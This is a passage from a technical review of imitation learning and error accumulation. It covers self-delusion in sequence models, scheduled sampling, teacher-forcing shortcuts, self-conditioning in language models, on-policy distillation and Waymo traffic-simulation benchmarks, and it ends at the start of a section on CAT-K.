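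With accurate weights, the extra cost is at most *μεT*, where *ε* is now the weighted error. But if the car stops in the middle of an open road, where no expert ever stopped, the recordings contain no example to weight. Spencer and colleagues proved their guarantees but could not show a practical gain on the standard benchmarks, which were too easy.

### When the expert knows something the model does not

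The disagreement over causes largely disappears when the expert acts on hidden information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model that predicts the expert perfectly can then still fail when it chooses its own actions. In one example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The model sees the choices and payouts but is never told which machine was best.

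If the expert plays machine 3 and gets no payout, the probability that machine 3 is best should rise from 20% to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is best, while getting no payout is only a third as likely. A model trained to predict the expert therefore learns to treat a choice as strong evidence that the chosen machine is best.

Suppose the model itself picks machine 3 at random and gets no payout. Its choice reveals nothing about the machines, so the correct probability is about 8%. But the model predicts as if the expert had chosen machine 3, which gives a probability of 33% and makes machine 3 its most likely next choice. Each further play of machine 3 raises this probability again, whether or not the machine pays out.

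Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. To avoid it, the model must treat its own actions as *interventions*, meaning actions set independently of the hidden cause, and learn only from their results. The uncorrected model settled on the wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each, while the corrected model moved towards the best machine in all three. Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to dialogue, where a model may treat its own earlier statement as if a knowledgeable person had written it.

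In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar problem more systematically, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. In some settings, the model based on recordings repeated its first random choice indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in the expert's error rate or in the reliability of the feedback could switch it between success and failure. The model that treated its own actions correctly matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. Experts who made more mistakes were easier to learn from, probably because their recordings looked more like the learner's own attempts.

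More recordings cannot remove this bias. Spencer and colleagues' argument that enough varied data leads to the right rule applies only when the learner has all the information the expert uses. Recordings also don't contain the result when the model chooses differently from the expert, for example by playing machine 2 where the expert played machine 3. Another recording that starts with machine 2 is no substitute, because it probably comes from a session in which machine 2 was best.

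Ortega and colleagues instead let the model choose, then ask an expert who knows the best machine what the expert would have done. In this training data, the model's choices add no information about which machine is best, so the model learns to discount them as evidence. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it fixes a problem that would remain even if the model predicted the expert perfectly.

Swamy and colleagues prove that closed-loop methods can eventually match the expert's average reward if the history gradually reveals the hidden information and the learner can recover from early mistakes. These methods can either query the expert or match the learner's rollouts to the expert's behaviour. Their bound for behaviour cloning adds up all the errors in a run, including the unavoidable early ones.

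They then hid the target speed from simulated runners but showed it to the expert. In one task, the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In the other, it learned the target speed at step 200. Giving behaviour cloning the last five steps of history lowered its reward. DAgger had no such sharp drop and eventually predicted the expert's actions better on its own rollouts. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to have little effect if the observations quickly reveal what the expert knows.

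### Hiding, removing or predicting past actions

One of several remedies that need no new labels is to hide the past at random during training, so that the model cannot depend on it. Both de Haan et al. and Wen et al. attribute this approach to *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018). *ChauffeurNet* reports that 30 million examples were not enough for standard behaviour cloning to handle complex driving. Random hiding helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less than finding the right inputs did.

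Wen and colleagues removed the information more selectively. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to produce features that make this prediction fail. But the previous and current actions have much in common, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the current one. They therefore gave the adversary the current action as well, which allows the policy to keep whatever information the two actions share. Added noise helps limit other unnecessary information in the features.

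The table shows average rewards in Wen and colleagues' tasks. DAgger used 1,000 expert queries, except for Humanoid, where it used 500,000.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, random hiding | Two frames, adversary | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
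| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Random hiding did badly here, perhaps because the earlier frame was the policy's only source of information about speed. The adversary did much better, but still fell far short of DAgger in Walker2d and Reacher. In Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the added noise had about ten times the prediction error of the plain two-frame policy on held-out data, yet earned more than twice the reward, so choosing between them by prediction error would have picked the worse policy. The adversary did not significantly improve results when the policy learned from images.

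Newer policies may need training that makes them rely more on past actions, not less. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, used a copying measure like Wen and colleagues' on three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary regression policies depended on the previous action more than the demonstrators did, but diffusion policies depended on it far less. This doesn't necessarily mean that diffusion policies ignore the past, because their random sampling can also make successive actions harder to predict.

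Torne and colleagues trained the policy to predict its past 16 actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain information about what it has done. During use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the actions it took. Across six simulated tasks, predicting past actions improved average performance by more than 60% over diffusion policies with the same history, and by more than 30% over policies without history. The gains were largest in tasks that require memory, such as returning a block to its original place.

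The extra prediction may not explain all of the improvement, because Torne and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then froze it. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that policies that predicted past actions did not always benefit from a longer history, and that freezing this part of the network contributed to success whether or not the policy predicted past actions. Its implementation and network differed from the original, so it is not an exact replication.

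### Which shortcuts rollouts can expose

Rollouts expose the copying shortcut because the model's own actions produce the misleading cue. Other cues remain reliable when the model acts.

| What the model relies on or lacks | Do ordinary rollouts expose the problem? | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last action or speed | Yes, for example when the car never restarts | Reweighted recordings, a reward, a discriminator or expert answers |
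| Its own choices, as evidence of what a better-informed expert knew | Yes, if later observations contradict them | Expert answers or a discriminator on rollouts, with enough history |
| A background feature that always accompanies the task | No, if the rollouts use the same scenes | Changing the feature independently of the task |
| Information missing from all its inputs | They show the failure but not the missing information | More memory or another sensor |

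Recent tests of large robot models, which receive camera images and a written instruction, mostly concern background features. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) trained these models on scenes in which a visual cue always matched the instruction. When the cue and the instruction later disagreed, a standard model followed the cue. Rollouts in the original scenes would not have revealed this error, however many were run. *CofactVLA* (2026) compares the model's processing with and without the instruction during training, and penalizes features that depend on the scene alone. On a real robot, this raised success in unfamiliar conditions by 52 percentage points. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which models act on the wording of the instruction instead of locating the named object in the image.

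An engineer who can control a system's starting state may not need to consult the expert again. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary that state to find which inputs they can safely hide. Under their assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it only on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with an arm, and it requires inputs that already separate the relevant factors.

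Some cues depend on both the scene and the robot's actions. In a food-packing task from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one first. Models learned to treat the sight of one remaining burger as the signal to pack the fries, without tracking whether they had packed a burger. This shortcut would never show up in successful rollouts from the usual starting point, but it could if the robot knocked a burger off the table or an engineer started the task with only one burger.

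## Experiments with text: models that read their own output

Training on rollouts needs no simulator when the output is text. Scheduled sampling, an early method of this kind, improved several systems in 2015, but it has a flaw that can affect any method that combines rollouts with recorded targets.

### Scheduled sampling and target mismatch

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each token during training, the model receives the true preceding token with probability *ε*, as in teacher forcing. Otherwise it receives a token it generated itself. Either way, the target is the next token of the recording. *ε* starts near 1, because an untrained model's own tokens are close to random, and gradually decreases.

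The table shows results for a small network that wrote captions for photographs. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with captions written by people.

| Preceding tokens during training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| True tokens only | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words instead of the model's own | 29.2 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 |

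Random words produced less than a quarter of the gain, so practice with the model's own output seems to have helped by more than just adding noise. The method also raised the standard score for analysing sentence grammar from 86.5 to 88.1, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Training only on the model's own tokens failed badly in both tasks.

Later that year, Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling trains models toward the wrong result, even with unlimited data. A language with only two equally likely strings, AA and BB, shows why. Under teacher forcing, the model learns to start with either letter and then repeat it.

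When the model supplies the first letter during training, it writes A half the time even if the recorded string is BB, and the target for the second letter is still B. Over many examples, the target is equally often A and B, whichever letter the model has written. The best prediction therefore ignores the first letter, and half of the trained model's output is AB or BA, which the language doesn't contain.

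Mixing in true tokens reduces the damage without removing it. If a share *ε* of the first letters is true, the best prediction repeats the first letter with probability

$$\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

The share of invalid output is 5% with 90% true letters and 25% with 50% true letters. Huszár shows more generally that, for pairs of tokens, as *ε* approaches zero, the optimum has the right frequencies at each position but no connection between the positions. In the extreme case, the network would use its memory only to count how many tokens it had written. Huszár suggests that the captioning system may have done well because its training stopped before it reached that point.

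This problem is *target mismatch*, where the recorded target is right for a different situation from the one the model is in. The same problem occurs when the car has driven straight through a junction but its target is still a left turn.

The photographs may also have protected the captioning system from target mismatch, which does the most harm when earlier tokens carry information that the rest of the input lacks. If each AA or BB came with a picture showing which string was correct, the model could predict the second letter from the picture, whatever it had written first.

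### Targets that remain valid after a mistake

In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested closed-loop training on a task without target mismatch. Their model searches a collection of texts for all the passages needed to answer a question. At each step, it receives the question and the passages it has picked so far, then picks the next one. A wrong passage stays in the input for the rest of the search, but the right target is still easy to work out, because any required passage that the model has not yet found is correct.

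A model trained only on correct histories found a missing passage 67% of the time when its history contained no mistakes and 28% of the time when it contained one. Part of this gap arose because mistakes are more common on hard questions. To isolate the effect of the mistakes themselves, Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the same histories, which raised success from 20.8% to 32.1%.

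They then let the current model run its own searches at the start of each round of training. Half of the training histories came from these searches. The target for each of these histories was the earliest missing passage, but training did not penalize the model for preferring another missing passage. The architecture, the loss and the rule for choosing wrong answers to compare against stayed the same. Both models did about equally well after clean histories, but the one trained partly on its own searches recovered from mistakes far more often.

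Artificially adding wrong passages to correct histories produced about half of this gain. Training on searches collected only once did little better, so most of the remaining gain came from collecting new searches as the model changed. DAgger was designed to get this kind of benefit by asking the expert again, although here a simple rule takes the expert's place.

Avoiding rollouts doesn't guarantee valid strings either. A *diffusion language model* starts with a response in which every position is masked and fills in several positions at a time. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) considers a language in which every string is all a's or all b's. A student model can achieve zero loss on partly masked recordings by copying any visible letter and choosing either letter with equal probability when none is visible. When it generates a string, however, it chooses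 the first few letters independently. If it starts by filling in ten positions at once, the chance that they all match is 1 in 512. Once the letters are mixed, the training loss doesn't constrain what the model does next, because no recording contains both letters.

### A shortcut created by teacher forcing

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task shows how teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning a decision at all. The task uses a graph in which several arms lead away from a start point, with the goal at the end of one arm. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of all the connections, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

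Only the first step involves a choice, because each point after that has a single connection leading further out. During teacher forcing, the model receives the true previous point, so it can predict the next one by looking up that connection, without using the goal. To predict the first point, it would have to trace the correct arm back from the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first point as a check, the models in most settings almost always followed that point's arm to its end, even when the goal was elsewhere.

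The lookup also removes most of the signal the model could have used to learn to plan. Once the model predicts every later point correctly, it can learn to trace a path backwards only from its errors on the first point, where it gets no credit for getting some of the tracing steps right. For example, if it had to find the right combination of five operations with ten candidates for each, it would face 100,000 possibilities.

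Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the researchers reversed the target path, so that it ran from goal to start, each step became a simple lookup and even small models solved the task. When they instead replaced the revealed part of the answer with uninformative tokens, most models could not fit even the training data, but some learned to solve the easier graphs.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes the broader conclusion. Standard training also failed in these experiments, even on graphs with nine points and a constant supply of new examples. But the task became learnable when training hid some of the earlier points or replaced them with random ones. The model then had to trace several connections at once, which taught it parts of the backward search. The model could also learn the task with ordinary teacher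 forcing when each arm's connections were listed in order, though still mixed with those of other arms.

Frydenlund concludes that the original failure is little evidence about next-token prediction in general. However, hiding or replacing points worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous. The two papers agree that revealing too much of the answer can leave a model without the signal it needs, but differ on how often this will matter outside such a simplified task.

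Replacing earlier points at random resembles scheduled sampling, but it doesn't cause target mismatch here. The graph and the goal determine the correct path, so the recorded target stays correct whichever previous point the model is given.

### How much the model's own mistakes matter

In the standard criticism of next-token predictors, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *pᵗ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of *s*:

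$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 690. The argument that long tasks are hopeless therefore also implies that small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. But the formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error, and experiments have found exceptions to both.

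In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of accumulating errors. They gave a model trained on Wikipedia articles either a passage from a real article or a passage it had written itself, and compared the quality of the 20 words it wrote next. If exposure bias were severe, the text should be much better after real passages, especially when the passages were long.

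The scores differed by about 1% or less, and the gap did not grow as the passages became longer. Human raters gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the continuations of real passages 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and about 0.12 points higher for how well they fitted the passage. The comparison of fit was somewhat biased against the model, because the passages it had written were harder to continue sensibly.

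The model could also recover from much worse input. Shuffling the words of a real passage lowered the score of the text the model wrote immediately afterwards by 6 to 10%, but the effect faded as it wrote more. This *self-recovery* contradicts the idea that every error makes the next one more likely.

He and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of the measure. A model that ignored everything it had read would show no exposure bias, because the source of the passage could not affect its output. The scores also reward fluent, plausible text. A biography that gets a date wrong and then continues smoothly would score only slightly lower, whereas a wrong number in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

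Other measurements can exaggerate exposure bias. *MemDLM* (2026) compares a diffusion language model's loss on partly masked recorded responses with its loss on responses that it has partly filled in itself. The second loss rises steeply relative to the first towards the end of generation. But both losses use the recorded response as the target. If the model has started a different but equally good answer, the recorded words no longer fit, and the loss rises even if the model continues its own answer perfectly. Some of the increase may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from exposure bias.

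A measure that *DistillLens* (2026) adapts from earlier work by Arora and colleagues avoids this by comparing a student model with a teacher model in whatever context the student has produced. It calculates

$$\text{excess error}=\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times100\%$$

where *R*(*l*) is the student's total divergence from the teacher over *l* steps of its own text, and *ε*(*l*) is its average divergence per step in text written by the teacher. If the student's divergence is 0.1 per step in the teacher's text and adds up to 13 over 100 steps of its own, the excess error is 30%.

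### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested error accumulation on a task where each step has a single correct answer. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each word. At each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

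All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't predict. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not by itself count as a new error.

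The decline might occur because thekind of task gets harder as the conversation grows, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but this drop shrank with model size and nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

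Self-conditioning can occur even when the input is familiar. A document that contains several mistakes is likely to contain more, so a model that predicts text well tends to continue the pattern. This would explain why self-conditioning also affects larger models. The effect resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the person it is imitating.

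The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that training with rewards favours success over likely continuations. Another is that these models worked out each turn afresh, as their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the input helped models that did not reason at length, which supports the second explanation. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results.

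Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for instance because the agent kept repeating an action that had failed. These figures depend on subjective judgements about what went wrong and are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

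### Measurements from 2026

An error can persist without growing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the entries in a ledger without reasoning at length. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers so that the count was ten too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still exactly ten too high. When a reminder of the exact correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

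*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) finds that, in longer answers, later errors depend more on whether the model's earlier text is correct than on how long that text is. But an early false statement may lead to later errors for reasons other than being false. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), researchers replaced a model's false statement with a true one and let the model continue, and the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The drop was not detectably different when the replacement was also false, so it cannot be attributed to the correction itself. The experiment used facts the models had not learned, and the result might differ for facts they had.

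Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that long reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its input. They gave models a problem together with an incorrect solution, usually from another model, and told the models to check it before writing their own. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 60 competition mathematics problems with 16 answers per problem.

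| Model | No draft | One incorrect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 36 |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, but they nearly always solved these problems, which left little room for an effect to show. The other models often repeated the structure of the faulty draft, and telling them explicitly that it was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers but improved with a majority vote among independent answers.

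These results can be reconciled with those of Sinha and colleagues if reasoning helps mainly by letting a model ignore earlier text. In the running-sum task, the model could work without the old answers, but Cheng and colleagues asked their models to study the incorrect draft.

Training can make models more resistant to such input. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models and found that incorrect context led them to make mistakes on problems they could otherwise solve. Reinforcement learning that put artificial errors in the context and rewarded correct answers largely preserved their accuracy, but it did not always make them better at correcting themselves over several turns. As in the retrieval experiments, artificial errors helped but did not fully replace practice with the model's own mistakes.

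### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the usual, open-loop form, the teacher generates the text and the student learns to predict it. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token.

A common loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_S(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

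where *π_S* and *π_T* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, *y* is a text that the student has written, *y*_{<t} is the part before token *t*, and *v* runs over all possible next tokens. The inner sum is the *reverse KL divergence*. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. To save computation, many systems look only at the token that the student actually wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the teacher 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3.

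The method is closely related to DAgger, with the teacher in the expert's role. It also removes the target mismatch of scheduled sampling. If a student learning the two-string language writes A, the teacher gives A as the target for the next letter, regardless of what the recordings contain.

Huszár argued in 2015 that a loss like this would suit models that generate text, because it is computed on the model's own output. It looked impractical then because real text provides examples but no probabilities. A teacher model can assign a probability to any text, which a human expert can't do. On-policy distillation therefore doesn't let a student learn directly from people. To imitate human writing, someone first has to train a teacher on human text, normally by teacher forcing.

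In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems. The teacher and the student had the same size and architecture, but only the teacher had trained on these problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of them and the student solved 14.4%. After distillation, the student outperformed its teacher, and on-policy distillation gave the best result.

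Several developers have since adopted the approach for much larger models. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe it or something similar. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching Qwen3's results on reasoning benchmarks for a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that the teacher evaluates every token, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, whereas a typical reward depends only on whether the final answer was right.

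On-policy distillation and learning from the teacher's own texts reached the same accuracy when Zhang, Gai and colleagues made sure that the student could represent the teacher. On-policy distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show that it is better than learning from the teacher's texts.

### When the teacher's scores mislead

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher's predictions are good even in contexts that the teacher would never have produced. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that gets stuck repeating the same words. The teacher also assigns these words a high probability, because a text that has already repeated itself many times is likely to do so again, and so the loss barely penalizes the loop. The student's mistakes make the teacher's predictions worse, much as a model's own mistakes make its later predictions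 worse in self-conditioning.

Scoring single tokens can also penalize the student for harmless differences in tokenization. If the student and the teacher split the same text into different tokens, the teacher may assign a low probability to the student's token. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* proposes comparing the two models over several continuations that are plausible under the teacher.

A teacher with higher benchmark scores doesn't always help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities that the student's training has not already covered. Teachers from the same family with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters were practically indistinguishable to the student.

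The student's writing can also lose diversity, because the reverse KL divergence penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not, but does less to discourage it from leaving out some of what the teacher would write. The *forward KL divergence*, which ordinary distillation uses, averages over the teacher's choices and penalizes omissions heavily. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes the forward version as covering the teacher's modes and the reverse version as seeking some of them.

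Suppose a teacher gives two good continuations a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. A weak student can learn only one of the following two distributions:

| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the student that keeps both good continuations, even though it often writes the bad one, while reverse KL favours the student that nearly always writes the same good continuation. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have zero loss under either measure, so the difference arises when the student is too limited to do so or its training is incomplete.

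Measurements in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) are consistent with this. The teacher was seriously uncertain about the next token for 18.5% of its tokens, and the student for only 6.8% of its own. The paper attributes the difference to reverse KL, but the student was also much smaller than the teacher, and this comparison alone cannot separate the two causes.

A benchmark that allows only one attempt at each problem can hide the loss of diversity. A model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores lower on one attempt but solves more than 99% of the problems within ten. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation often improves success on the first attempt while success over many attempts stops rising. It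 attributes part of the problem to updates on tokens where the student and the teacher already nearly agree. Each of these updates teaches the student little, but together they steadily reduce the variety of its output.

Losing some variety may be acceptable in a model that only has to solve problems, if it also makes fewer errors. The loss is more serious in a model that imitates people, because different people respond differently to the same situation. Language models that play human users, for example to test a customer-service system, need this variety and also have to stay in character over many turns. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models shift more in personality during long conversations, which they consider consistent with self-conditioning. Accuracy is a poor measure of this drift, since real users also make mistakes and change their minds. A better test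 would compare how the behaviour of simulated and real users changes over a conversation.

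## Traffic simulation benchmarks: which rollouts make useful training data

Researchers can't ask the drivers in a traffic recording what they would have done from a slightly different position. A model that trains on its own simulated traffic therefore often takes its targets from the recorded future, which risks target mismatch. Whether such training helps depends on the rollouts. Traffic simulation offers unusually direct evidence on this because a public benchmark scores complete rollouts, and one group has used it to compare many kinds of training rollout on the same base model.

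### The task and the realism score

Developers test self-driving software in simulated traffic. The simplest simulation replays the recorded movements of other road users, but these don't change when the self-driving car does something new. If it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the replayed car behind may drive into it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for models of road users that can react. It uses recordings made by Waymo, which operates self-driving cars.

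In each scene, the model receives a map and about one second of movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It must simulate the next eight seconds for all of them 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. The dataset has about 487,000 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. The rules require closed-loop execution, in which each step depends on the simulated steps before it, but entrants may train their models in open loop.

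The simulations should resemble recorded traffic statistically, without having to repeat what happened in the recording. Waymo's *Sim Agents* lists the features that the realism score compares:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest road user, time to collision |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light (since 2025) |

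For each road user and feature, the metric sorts the values from the 32 simulations into a histogram. It then looks up the share *P* of simulated values that fall into the same bin as the recorded value. Over *T* recorded steps, the likelihood of the recording is the geometric mean

$$m=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(k_t)\Big)^{1/T}$$

where *k_t* is the bin that contains the recorded value at step *t*. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods and lies between 0 and 1. In the original version, collisions and leaving the road counted twice as much as the other features.

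The histogram doesn't record when things happen, so a simulated car can brake a second late without lowering its score. For the same reason, a perfect copy of the recording doesn't score 1. If a recorded car stands still half the time and drives at 10 metres a second for the rest, 32 exact copies put half the simulated speeds in each of two bins, and the likelihood for speed is 0.5. In 2023, copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall.

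A varied set of 32 simulations tends to score higher because it is more likely to include the recorded behaviour. Montali and colleagues found that a forecasting model called Wayformer scored 11% higher when they sampled different futures from it than when they repeated its most probable future 32 times.

Wayformer, which was trained in open loop, also showed signs of compounding error. Its most probable future scored 0.575 when it made a new forecast every half second, but only 0.338 when it did so every tenth of a second. The winner of the 2023 challenge was the only entry that used closed-loop training, but it differed from the others in so many other ways that its win can't be attributed to that training.

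### Motion as a sequence of tokens

Many of the leading models treat traffic like text. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) uses a vocabulary of 384 short movements, each a change in position and direction over a tenth of a second. It builds the vocabulary by picking a recorded movement at random, discarding all others within about 3.5 centimetres of it, and repeating until the vocabulary is full. Rounding a recorded movement to the nearest one in the vocabulary introduces an average error of about 1 centimetre.

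*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with movements that last half a second. Its transformer receives the map and the past movements of all road users, then predicts a probability for each road user's possible next movements. To simulate traffic, it draws one movement per road user, updates the scene and repeats. Different draws can send the same car left or right at a junction, so the model can represent several modes without averaging them.

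*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a trade-off between token accuracy and sequence length. Simulating 128 road users for eight seconds takes 10,240 tokens with 0.1-second steps and 2,048 with 0.5-second steps. However, a road user can't react to anything new until its current movement ends, so longer steps can delay its reactions.

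Both systems choose each token from the position that the previous tokens have reached, which prevents rounding errors from adding up. For example, a car might travel 5.3 metres in each half second when the nearest available movements are 5.0 and 5.5 metres long. Rounding each step separately gives 5.5 three times, which puts the car 0.6 metres ahead of its recorded position. If the program starts from the rounded position each time, it picks 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, and the error is only 0.1 metres. The training inputs are therefore slightly off the recorded path. Some researchers count this as a form of closed-loop training, although it doesn't use the model's own choices.

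Philion and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also added random errors to prepare their models for covariate shift. In this *noisy tokenisation*, the program sometimes replaces the closest movement with another one nearby. The target in Trajeglish is then the movement that leads back to the recording, while in SMART it is the next movement of the altered path. Philion and colleagues note that noise in the positions of other road users can make the model less responsive to them.

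### Data as Demonstrator

Instead of adding random errors, training can use the errors that the model makes. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, proposed a way to do this without asking an expert. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict each recorded state from the one before.
2. Run the model from the start of each recording, feeding its predictions back in as inputs.
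3. Pair the state that the model reached at each step with the recorded state at the next step.
4. Add these pairs to the training data, train a new model on everything, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the model that predicts best on validation recordings.

The recording replaces the expert in DAgger, and the target is always to return to the recorded path by the next step. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but it is only as good as the best single model for all the collected pairs. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues point out in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that new pairs may conflict, because similar inputs can have different targets. In that case, even the best model may be poor.

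In an experiment with a toy car on a slotted track, a standard method learned a model in which errors could grow by about 1.2% per step, or roughly 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator produced a model in which errors slowly shrank. It reduced the typical error when predicting 300 steps ahead from 54% of the track's length to 3%.

A driver at a junction can choose where to go. If the recorded driver turned left and the model's car turned right, which was just as realistic, the two cars might be 20 metres apart two seconds later. The training target is then whichever half-second movement ends closest to the recorded car, perhaps a swerve across the oncoming lane. Because of this target mismatch, the model learns to swerve even though it made no mistake.

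The recorded path can be a poor guide even when the model's car goes the same way as the driver. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a road user in a dangerous situation, for whom abruptly returning to the recorded path may not be the most realistic response.

### CAT-K

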